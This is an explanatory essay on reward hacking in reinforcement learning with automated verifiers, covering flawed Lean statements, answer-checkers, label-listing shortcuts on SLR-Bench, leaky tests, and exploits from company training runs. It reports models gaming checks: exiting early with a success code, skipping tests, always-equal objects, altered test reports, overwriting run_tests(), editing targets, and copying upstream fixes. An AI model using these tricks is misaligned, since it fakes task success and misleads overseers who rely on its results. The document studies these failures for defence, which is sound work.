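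The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. Half of those 398 are axiom declarations in ProverBench, which let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it. The audit establishes that faults are common in these benchmarks, but not what share of the problems they affect, because the 13 versions overlap heavily, one problem can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. Of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 42 were real.

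A theorem in an early version of CombiBench had a subtler fault, which the maintainers have since corrected. The original problem comes from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist and concerns an endless repeating string of the letters a and b. Its shortest repeating block has length N > 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. A finite word is "ubiquitous" if it appears in the string with an a after it, with a b after it, with an a before it and with a b before it. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

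The Lean version expressed the condition that N is the *shortest* period as the hypothesis that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. A string has period p if moving it along by p places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every string. But N is greater than 2ⁿ and therefore greater than 0, so the hypothesis implies that 0 is not a period. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion can be proved from them.

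A model found this and produced a proof of a few lines that never mentions ubiquitous words. The kernel correctly accepted it. The model succeeded if the request was to prove the formal statement, but if the request was to solve the Olympiad problem, the proof is a false positive caused by a specification gap. Even a flawless kernel in a fully sealed harness would accept it. The fix is to require only that no number *between* 0 and N is a period.

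Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, and after the corrections one solved three and the other two. Some statements in ProofNet had been too weak, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version.

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, a model can prove it from the contradiction without solving the intended problem. Training amplifies hacks most when a hard problem has an easy exploit like this one. A statement that is impossible to prove does no harm in training unless the harness has a flaw that lets invalid proofs pass, in which case every passing proof exploits that flaw.

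### Translations that language models judge

Training needs many thousands of formal statements, far more than experts can write by hand, so developers have models translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Lean can check that a translation is grammatical, but not that it means the same as the original.

The LongCat team had two other language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, read each problem and its translation and vote on whether they matched. The team used the same test to score its own translator. A perfect score on miniF2F therefore means that for every problem, at least one of the permitted attempts passed both Lean's syntax check and the models' vote. The team also tested the official statements in its proving benchmarks for consistency and, where one failed, substituted its own model's translation.

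An approximating verifier can thus determine which theorems a defining verifier goes on to check. The audit gives some idea of how well model judges do this task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for six kinds of translation error in 92 problems. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors and GPT-5.2 caught 91%, but at least 70% of their alarms were false. The models were worst at noticing errors in logical structure, such as contradictory premises. Newer models may do better.

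Specification gaps are easier to manage in formal mathematics because the statement exists before any model tries to prove it and is usually short. One careful reading by an expert protects against every misleading proof that a policy might later write for it, whereas an audit of outputs has to continue for as long as training does. However, it is hard to find enough experts to read the statements in a large training set.

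### Erdős problems in easier forms

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open, and AI developers have used them to test their systems. Open problems avoid the risk that a model has memorised the answer, but there is no known solution to compare with the formal version of the problem.

Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that this version was weaker than the claim Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. In problem 480, the Lean statement required m to be non-zero when it should have required n to be. Mathematicians describe these as errors in the statements, not as changes to the problems, as people do when a verifier has only approximated their intent.

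Sometimes the intent itself is unclear. In another project, a proof-search system attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems available at the time and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom trace these nine statements to seven problems and count only four of the problems as unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, problem 138, the system had settled only a variant. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of certain sets without specifying which of several definitions applies. The system disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open, so nobody can correctly judge the result until someone decides which definition to use.

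Adamczewski and Bloom designed their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, with this experience in mind. The research organisation Epoch AI published it. It consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which a model has to prove or disprove in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. An existing library supplied 50 of the Lean statements. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original. Where a problem was badly posed, he picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

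Other benchmarks of open problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to test. Adamczewski and Bloom have four objections to this approach:

- Most open problems ask for a proof of a general claim, so no such object exists to be tested.
- A passing result may be only evidence. One benchmark accepts a formula if it matches a known value to many decimal places, which makes the formula plausible but doesn't prove it.
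- Each problem needs its own checking code, and people make mistakes in it. In July 2026, one benchmark removed two problems because their checkers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions.
- If the object doesn't exist, the task is impossible. The same benchmark estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of its problems, whereas in Lean a model can succeed by disproving the conjecture.

The third objection is the most relevant to reward hacking. A benchmark with 50 separate checkers needs 50 correct implementations, whereas Lean checks every proof with the same kernel, so securing that kernel protects every problem. Each problem still needs its own formal statement, so a specification gap is still possible, but a short statement is easier to review than a program.

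Requiring proofs in Lean limits which problems can be used, because Mathlib must already contain the concepts needed to state a problem, or they must be quick to define. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument depends on known results that nobody has yet added to the library. Such failures are false negatives, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

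In the first official runs, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Correct proofs and mathematical understanding

Even a valid proof of exactly the right statement may not give mathematicians what they wanted. In a forum discussion among Lean users, Myers and Asher (2026) considered a batch of AI solutions to Erdős problems, of which human graders had labelled 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Joseph Myers pointed out that formalising the solutions could help separate those two groups but would do much less to show whether the results were interesting.

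On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a much broader complaint in a joint declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies treating solved problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

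The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), summarises the rest of the argument. Famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually required a new idea. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea until students could learn it. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They say companies have announced some solutions too hastily to identify what is new or to credit earlier work. They also worry about students, who work on problems partly to develop the skills they need for research.

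This is a purpose gap. Better checking wouldn't answer the signatories, because they don't say that the proofs are wrong or that they prove the wrong theorems. Their argument has the same structure as the problem of an over-optimised reward, though. The number of solved problems tracked understanding well when people solved them, because they seldom solved a famous problem without learning something. A system that searches directly for proofs may break that link. The declaration gives a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured how much understanding AI proofs produce compared with human ones.

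The best reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed many times. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, was written over decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. An AI system's output may also take many mathematicians to interpret, as some human work already does.

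Nguyen works for a company with a stake in the question, but is right that history shows a proof can be valuable before anyone fully understands it. The example is a weaker answer to the complaint about speed, because mathematicians had decades to digest the classification while they were producing it.

One of the new Erdős results gives some support to both sides. Suppose every selection from n different positive whole numbers, none larger than N, has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in Lean by showing that for any fraction, some set with this property has all its numbers below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

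The formal proof settled the conjecture without making the reason clear. While trying to understand it, Bloom reworked its matrix argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, and published a detailed sketch. The machine's proof began to lead to understanding only because an expert chose to spend time on it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such sketches as placeholders until experts write full papers, and say that the effect of these results on mathematics will depend on people understanding the ideas in them.

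To reward understanding directly, a company would have to set a different task, such as explaining a proof so that other mathematicians can use its ideas. Lean's kernel can't check whether an explanation succeeds, so the verifier for that task would only approximate the intent.

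## Answer keys and labelled examples

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics uses a much simpler check, which compares the model's final answer with an answer key, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. An answer either matches the key or doesn't, so this check seems as exact as a chess result. Matching the key defines success in a quiz that awards points only for final answers. But developers who train a model on such problems usually want it to reason correctly, and the key contains no information about reasoning.

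The specification here is that the final answer matches the key. The code may compare the two incorrectly, which is an implementation gap. An unsound argument can also reach the right answer, which is a specification gap if the intent is sound reasoning.

### Deciding whether two answers are equal

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the output, removes irrelevant details such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the key. One of the checkers tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) makes up to three comparisons. It looks for identical text, then for numbers that are equal within a small tolerance, and then uses algebra software to check whether the two expressions are equivalent.

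Xin rewrote known answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any checker that rejected one was wrong. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four used the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With one of those settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

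Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so we can't tell from Xin's figures how many right answers a training run would lose. Gupta and Joshi report a more direct measurement, an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. They also describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

Rule-based checkers make the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer, less often. One of Xin's four checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted answers that were off by one only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A model would struggle to exploit this, because getting that close usually takes as much work as getting the answer right.

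### Rules that reject and models that accept

A language model can compare answers more flexibly than fixed rules can. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies both kinds of checker, first on stored answers and then in training.

The first part used 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the key, and its judgements agreed closely with those of two people on a sample. When three popular rule-based checkers were run on solutions from a strong model, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But the simplest checker accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and the other two accepted about 92% to 93%. On general science questions, the three accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

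In one rejected solution, the model gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. In another, it wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the symbol for "n choose 4". Such rejections were more common with stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a combined checker. The rules went first, and a small language model gave a second opinion on every answer they rejected. This table compares the rules alone with two versions of that second checker:

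| Second checker | Best average score on six benchmarks | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | No |
| A general language model | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning had improved the second checker on stored answers. It recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and made fewer false acceptances per correct one. During training, though, the policy began producing outputs that this checker wrongly accepted, such as a single symbol like "{" or a long string of gibberish. One problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3. The policy answered "{", and the checker accepted this as a set containing only 0.3 and therefore equal to 0.3. The reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell steeply.

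The general model's better record may not last. When the researchers tried "{" and similar empty answers on it directly, it accepted 23.6% of them, not much below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. They suspect their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A third kind of model checker, which outputs a verdict without writing out reasoning first, resisted nearly all the attacks. In a training run with that checker, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

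The rule-based checkers therefore erred mostly by rejecting right answers, while the model-based checkers' damaging errors came from accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi warn against generalizing this to all rule-based and model-based checkers. Rules tend to reject too much when they compare an answer with a key, but they can accept too much when they test some other property in place of the real goal.

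### Right answers from wrong arguments

A perfect comparison would still accept a lucky answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for final answers alone. Four annotators then looked for solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. They found six patterns, including these:

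- *Numerical coincidence.* The solution simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which happens to give the correct value of 1/4.
- *Harmless error.* It finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x.
- *Overgeneralisation.* It tests a claim for n = 1, 2 and 3 and then asserts it for every n.
- *Miracle step.* After some confused working, the correct answer appears with nothing to support it.

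To investigate the miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. The researchers think the model probably memorised some answers before this training began, but they say the evidence is only correlational.

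They then trained the same starting model with a different reward. A second model scored the whole solution against a list of requirements written for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless errors became more common, apparently because the solutions were longer.

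A lot of unsound reasoning remained after training with the final-answer reward, but there is no count from before training to show whether the reward made it worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the requirements and judged the final solutions, although a human check found no sign that it favoured the new method.

It can be hard to decide which solutions should count as unsound. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines "solution hacking" as reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the ability a problem is meant to test. The paper reports solution hacking in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems and 37.4% of solutions on HLE, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. Across leading models, it accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct. These estimates come from an automated judge that agreed with human experts about 75%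 of the time and missed many of the cases the experts had flagged.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a search replaced the number theory they expected. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes that multiply to the given number must be the right ones. If the question asked only for the primes, the answer is a complete success. This is a purpose gap, because an examiner who hoped to measure skill in number theory has a reason to write a different question. Guessing an answer without ruling out the alternatives is different, because then the solution doesn't establish the result.

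### Trains and labels

Some tasks have too many correct answers for an answer key to list. If the task is to find a rule that explains some examples, a model can write the same rule in many equivalent ways, and a checker that compared its wording with a key would reject most of them. A common solution is to run the model's rule on the examples and check whether it gives the right labels.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that separates the two groups. The checker, which the paper calls a "perfect symbolic judge", runs the model's program and passes it if the program implies "eastbound" for every train labelled eastbound and for no train labelled westbound.

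In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers show what this checker misses. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. One good answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also just repeat the labels:

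`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The checker runs this list and tests whether train0 is eastbound. This test succeeds because the list contains that statement. The checker then tests whether train1 is eastbound. Nothing in the list implies that it is, and Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so the list passes even though it contains no rule.

To detect such answers, the researchers use *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They give every train and car a new name, keep the colours and other properties, and run the same answer again. The names are arbitrary, so a rule about properties should still work:

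| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound train, with a red car | train0 | t1 |
| Westbound train, with a blue car | train1 | t2 |
| Result for the red-car rule | Pass | Pass |
| Result for the list of labels | Pass | Fail, because t1 isn't on the list |

An answer that passes with the old names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

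### Which models listed the labels

Helff and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels. The models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never used a shortcut. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the paper's table adds up to 83). Together, the models used 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest.

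GPT-5-nano produced 368 of these roughly 500 shortcuts, so the total mostly reflects that one small model. The other models show the same pattern, with about four shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half.

The case for blaming RLVR is weaker. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, and the paper marks their training as presumed. The models also differ in many other ways. The Olmo family is more informative because its training is public. Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B both had RLVR and used no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, used 13 in 1,000. The researchers take this as a sign that longer training reinforces shortcuts, but that is a small number from a single comparison.

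AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* extends the test to more than 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort. More than half produced no shortcuts, including strong reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. OpenAI's models account for about 97% of all the shortcuts. This suggests that the cause is more specific than RLVR in general, perhaps the tasks or checkers that a developer used.

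The leaderboard also complicates the finding about effort:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |

More thinking gives a model more chances to find a shortcut, but it also gives it more chances to find the real rule.

### Two runs that differed only in the verifier

Counts from finished models can't show where the habit came from, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, with the same recipe and a maximum reward of 10. One copy got its reward from the checker that uses the original names, and the other from the checker that uses new names. They recorded scores from both checkers in both runs.

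In the run with the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training score kept rising while the score under new names levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

This is much better evidence than the comparison between finished models, because only the verifier differed between the two runs. It shows that a model can learn to stop looking for rules even when the verifier is a deterministic program with no bugs. It is still one pair of runs, with one fairly small model and one family of puzzles, and the researchers say larger models may behave differently.

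The new checker also catches only lists that rely on the trains' names. A model could instead list the eastbound trains by their properties, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car in first place, or a long white car in second place", and so on through the examples. Renaming the trains wouldn't affect this list, so it would pass both checkers and wouldn't show up in the measured gap. The renaming checker is therefore a better approximation of the intent, but it doesn't define what a general rule is.

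### Was the question badly put?

One could defend listing the labels as a fair answer, because the puzzle asks for something that separates the trains and the list does separate them. Whether this defence works depends on the wording of the prompt, which Helff and colleagues print in the 2025 paper. The prompt tells the model to write a Prolog rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.` that determines a train's direction from its composition. The rule may use only the predicates (properties and relations) that the prompt defines, and the model should aim for the shortest correct rule, meaning the one with the fewest conditions in its body.

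The models' shortcuts came in two forms. In the blatant form, GPT-5-mini wrote `eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).` and so on up to train9. These statements have no conditions, so in a sense they are as short as possible, but they don't have the form that the prompt requires and they ignore the composition of the trains. This is a hack, because the question was clear enough and the checker didn't enforce it.

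In the disguised form, GPT-5 wrote a rule saying that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. This is harder to condemn because the rule has the required form, uses a permitted predicate, and arguably describes the train's composition. The prompt doesn't forbid naming particular cars or require the rule to work for trains the model hasn't seen. The list falls short if a shorter rule exists, but the prompt only tells the model to aim for the shortest one. A model that had searched honestly and failed might offer the same list as its best attempt.

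The people who set the puzzles would still reject the disguised list, since they built the puzzles to test whether a model can infer a general rule. By the test used for the other verifiers, the checker only approximates their intent, and the list is a false positive. The prompt is partly at fault, though. It omits a requirement included in the 2026 paper's own illustration of the task, that the rule should capture "the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". If the prompt included that requirement, a list of named cars would clearly break the instructions too.

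The researchers have since changed the checker and now treat the old passes as mistakes. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a page where anyone can try the test, the dataset now includes both versions of the checker, and the field for the original has "shortcuts" in its name.

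## Software tests

The SLR-Bench checker ran a model's rule on a few trains and compared the results with the labels. Similarly, a software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a test suite can find mistakes only on inputs that somebody thought to include.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years and False for all other years. The suite has three tests, which expect True for 2024, False for 2023 and True for 2000. This function passes all three:

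```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line returns True if the year is divisible by 4. But in the modern calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, but the function returns True for it. A fourth test, for 1900, would catch this mistake but not every possible mistake.

A finite test suite can sometimes be complete. If a function only had to handle the years 1 to 9999, the suite could check every year, and a program that passed would always give the right answer. Most useful programs accept far too many inputs for that. People also want software to have qualities that can't be checked by comparing outputs, such as code that a colleague can understand and change.

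### Passing the tests and avoiding them

Two other programs would earn the same reward. One hard-codes the answers, returning True for 2024 and 2000 and False for everything else. The other exits before the tests run, with the exit code that normally means success.

The original function and the program with stored answers both exploit a specification gap, because they actually return what the three tests require. The program that exits early exploits an implementation gap, which is a case of tampering. More tests would catch the first two programs, but the third would "pass" a suite of any size.

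All three count as reward hacking, although the first function looks like an ordinary mistake. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes false positives that arise passively, from tests that check too little, from cases where an agent exploits a leak or a flaw. One experiment directly tested whether training increases the passive kind.

### The same tasks with leaky and hardened tests

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, basing the reward on the original "leaky" tests in some runs and on the extra "hardened" tests in others. The two setups were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang committed to the main predictions and analyses in writing before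 collecting the data.

On problems held out from training, models trained on the hardened tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, well within the 1.5-point maximum loss Zhang had set in advance. But training had added only about two or three points on the held-out MBPP problems, so a loss near 0.74 points would have cancelled a good part of the gain.

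The leaky tests rewarded wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the model before training it and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted where false positives would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded outputs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

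Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. One problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution used to produce the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the correct answer is 1. Another problem asks whether the brackets in an expression balance. One of its tests uses an empty string, but the instructions don't specify how the function should handle it.

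Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 rewarded outputs that had failed the extra tests. Of these, 1,342, or 47.57%, were truly wrong. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the figure depended on the rules for excusing a failure. It began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results:

| Model | Correlation between audit and rewarded false positives | Share that were truly wrong | False positives as a share of passes during training |
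|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 0.80 | 47.57% | Flat |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 0.81 | 45.37% | Fell slightly |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.70 | 62.78% | Flat |

### Why the errors didn't spread

The share of false positives among the Qwen model's passing programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Fresh runs of 800 steps with the two other models also showed no growth, though a modest rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. On a simple account of reward hacking, the share should have grown, because a policy under sustained training finds the gap between the verifier and the intent and exploits it more and more. Here the gap was large, and the wrong programs passed every time. In about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive reinforcement in those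 groups went to programs that failed the extra tests.

According to Zhang, training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new exploits. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong results on most of the problems where false positives persisted. On the problem with the most false positives, the 55 truly wrong programs all differed, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating.

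This fits the mathematics of an ideal run, which leaves the ratio of hacks to correct answers unchanged. It also helps that these errors had little in common. A misunderstanding about leap years gets no reward on a problem about brackets, so the model can't learn a single error that would be rewarded across the training set, as an early exit would be.

Knowing that the tests only approximated the intent, and where they leaked, was enough to predict which problems would reward wrong code, but not that training would make the model worse. On average, training hardly did. The leaky tests did exaggerate progress, giving 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened tests with no matching gain in ability.

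These were small models writing short functions, and the results may differ for longer programs. *SpecBench* (2026) gives a coding agent visible tests of single features and withholds tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check three commands separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the difference between the visible and hidden test scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* calls this difference a reward hacking gap, but some of it is probably ordinary failure to make the parts work together.

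### A puzzle with an editable answer

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a task simple enough to measure tampering exactly. The model has to make a target number using each of the given numbers exactly once. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, for example, 2 × 3 + 7 works. One file holds the puzzle and a space for the answer, and a second file holds the test. The model can rewrite both.

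A model that finds only 2 + 3 + 7 can change the puzzle's target to 12 or replace the test with a line that always returns True. The training reward depends on the files after the model's edits, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle. The puzzle's rules define what counts as a solution, so there is no specification gap and every hack here is tampering.

Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit a loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the same loophole was open to them.

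The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of those kept were hacks, which o4-mini had written without being prompted to cheat. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same test they had exploited.

After this stage, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, to hack in 96.3% of its final answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation, but its hacking rate stayed near zero. Fewer than 200 examples were enough for reinforcement learning to produce hacking in some models but not all.

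The examples also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, one of the tricks in o4-mini's solutions. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking by itself always changed the target instead.

The most effective remedy the team tried was removing the hacks from the examples beforehand. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Penalizing detected hacks also preserved real performance. Strict instructions not to touch the tests stopped the hacking, but the model also stopped solving puzzles.

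*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were hacks. A model trained on the test result alone quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second, learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept hacking very low and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true result. This worked because most of the demonstrations were honest, and the paper doesn't claim that the method always prevents hacking.

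### Overwriting the test function

A similar experiment used programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. Because of a flaw in the setup, a model could replace the real function by defining its own with the same name.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tried this in about one output in 1,100. In every run without a countermeasure, the model found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers on test problems were hacks, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. Models trained without the flaw almost never hacked. One short piece of code worked on every problem, and unlike in MBPP, the behaviour took over despite being very rare at the start.

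When a monitor flagged an output as a hack, the researchers either subtracted reward from it or left it out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero, while exclusion allowed a rate of 0.9%. Exclusion was weaker because it didn't discourage the related habit of replacing the function while also solving the problem, and that habit kept growing.

When the researchers randomly reversed 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, penalties left an average hacking rate of 15%, and one of three runs learned the exploit. Penalties based on a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, reduced hacking to zero, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the labels didn't count. With only three runs for each method, the ranking is uncertain, but this is another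 case in which a checker's overall accuracy poorly predicted the effect of training with it.

### Flaws in the companies' own training runs

Leading AI companies have found similar flaws while training their own models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, which had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. The model found two exploits that spread to nearly every training environment. Each became rare soon after the team fixed the bug that allowed it.

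At Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to exploit coding environments from the company's production training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later built the same three flaws into environments of their own, which Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe. Together, the two companies' flaws were:

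| Exploit | How it earned the reward | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Ends the program before the tests have finished, with the code for success | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Skipped tests | Raises a signal that makes the testing tool skip the tests | OpenAI |
| Always-equal object | Returns an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer | Anthropic |
| Altered report | Uses a configuration file to change the reported result to "passed" | Anthropic |

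All four exploit implementation gaps. None depends on what the program is supposed to do, so each can work on thousands of unrelated tasks.

Baker and colleagues also found exploits that worked only on particular problems. Where a specification gap left most of the required behaviour untested, the model wrote *stubs*, placeholders with no working code. In other problems it read the expected answers from the test files, recovered the reference solution from leftover compiled files, or made its own version of a software library in which the checking functions always succeeded. These exploits appeared as smaller spikes during training. OpenAI had already forbidden the model to edit the tests and the testing tool, but some tests relied on outside libraries that it could still change.

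The list shows that a single bug in a shared harness can corrupt the reward for nearly a whole training set. The two widespread exploits were also the easier ones to notice, and the researchers say that they might have missed others, so the list can't show what share of hacking comes from weak tests and what share from flawed harnesses.

Developers can close many of these routes by separating the agent from its grader. *Multi-step SWE* runs each verifier in a separate container, on a copy of the files that the agent produced. For tasks that ask the agent to make a program faster, the reward is 1 if the program's outputs are still correct and the speed-up exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Without the correctness check, an agent could earn the reward with a program that runs fast because it does nothing.

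### Finding the fix instead of writing it

A sealed grader can't detect where a solution came from. *The Verification Horizon* studies this problem with tasks taken from real software projects. Its pipeline finds a past change that fixed a fault, restores the project to its earlier state and gives an agent the fault to repair. The project's tests determine the reward, and the pipeline keeps a task only if those tests fail before the original fix and pass after it. The original fix is often still online, so an agent with internet access could copy it and pass.

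The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. An automated review of the agent's attempts still found many suspect behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
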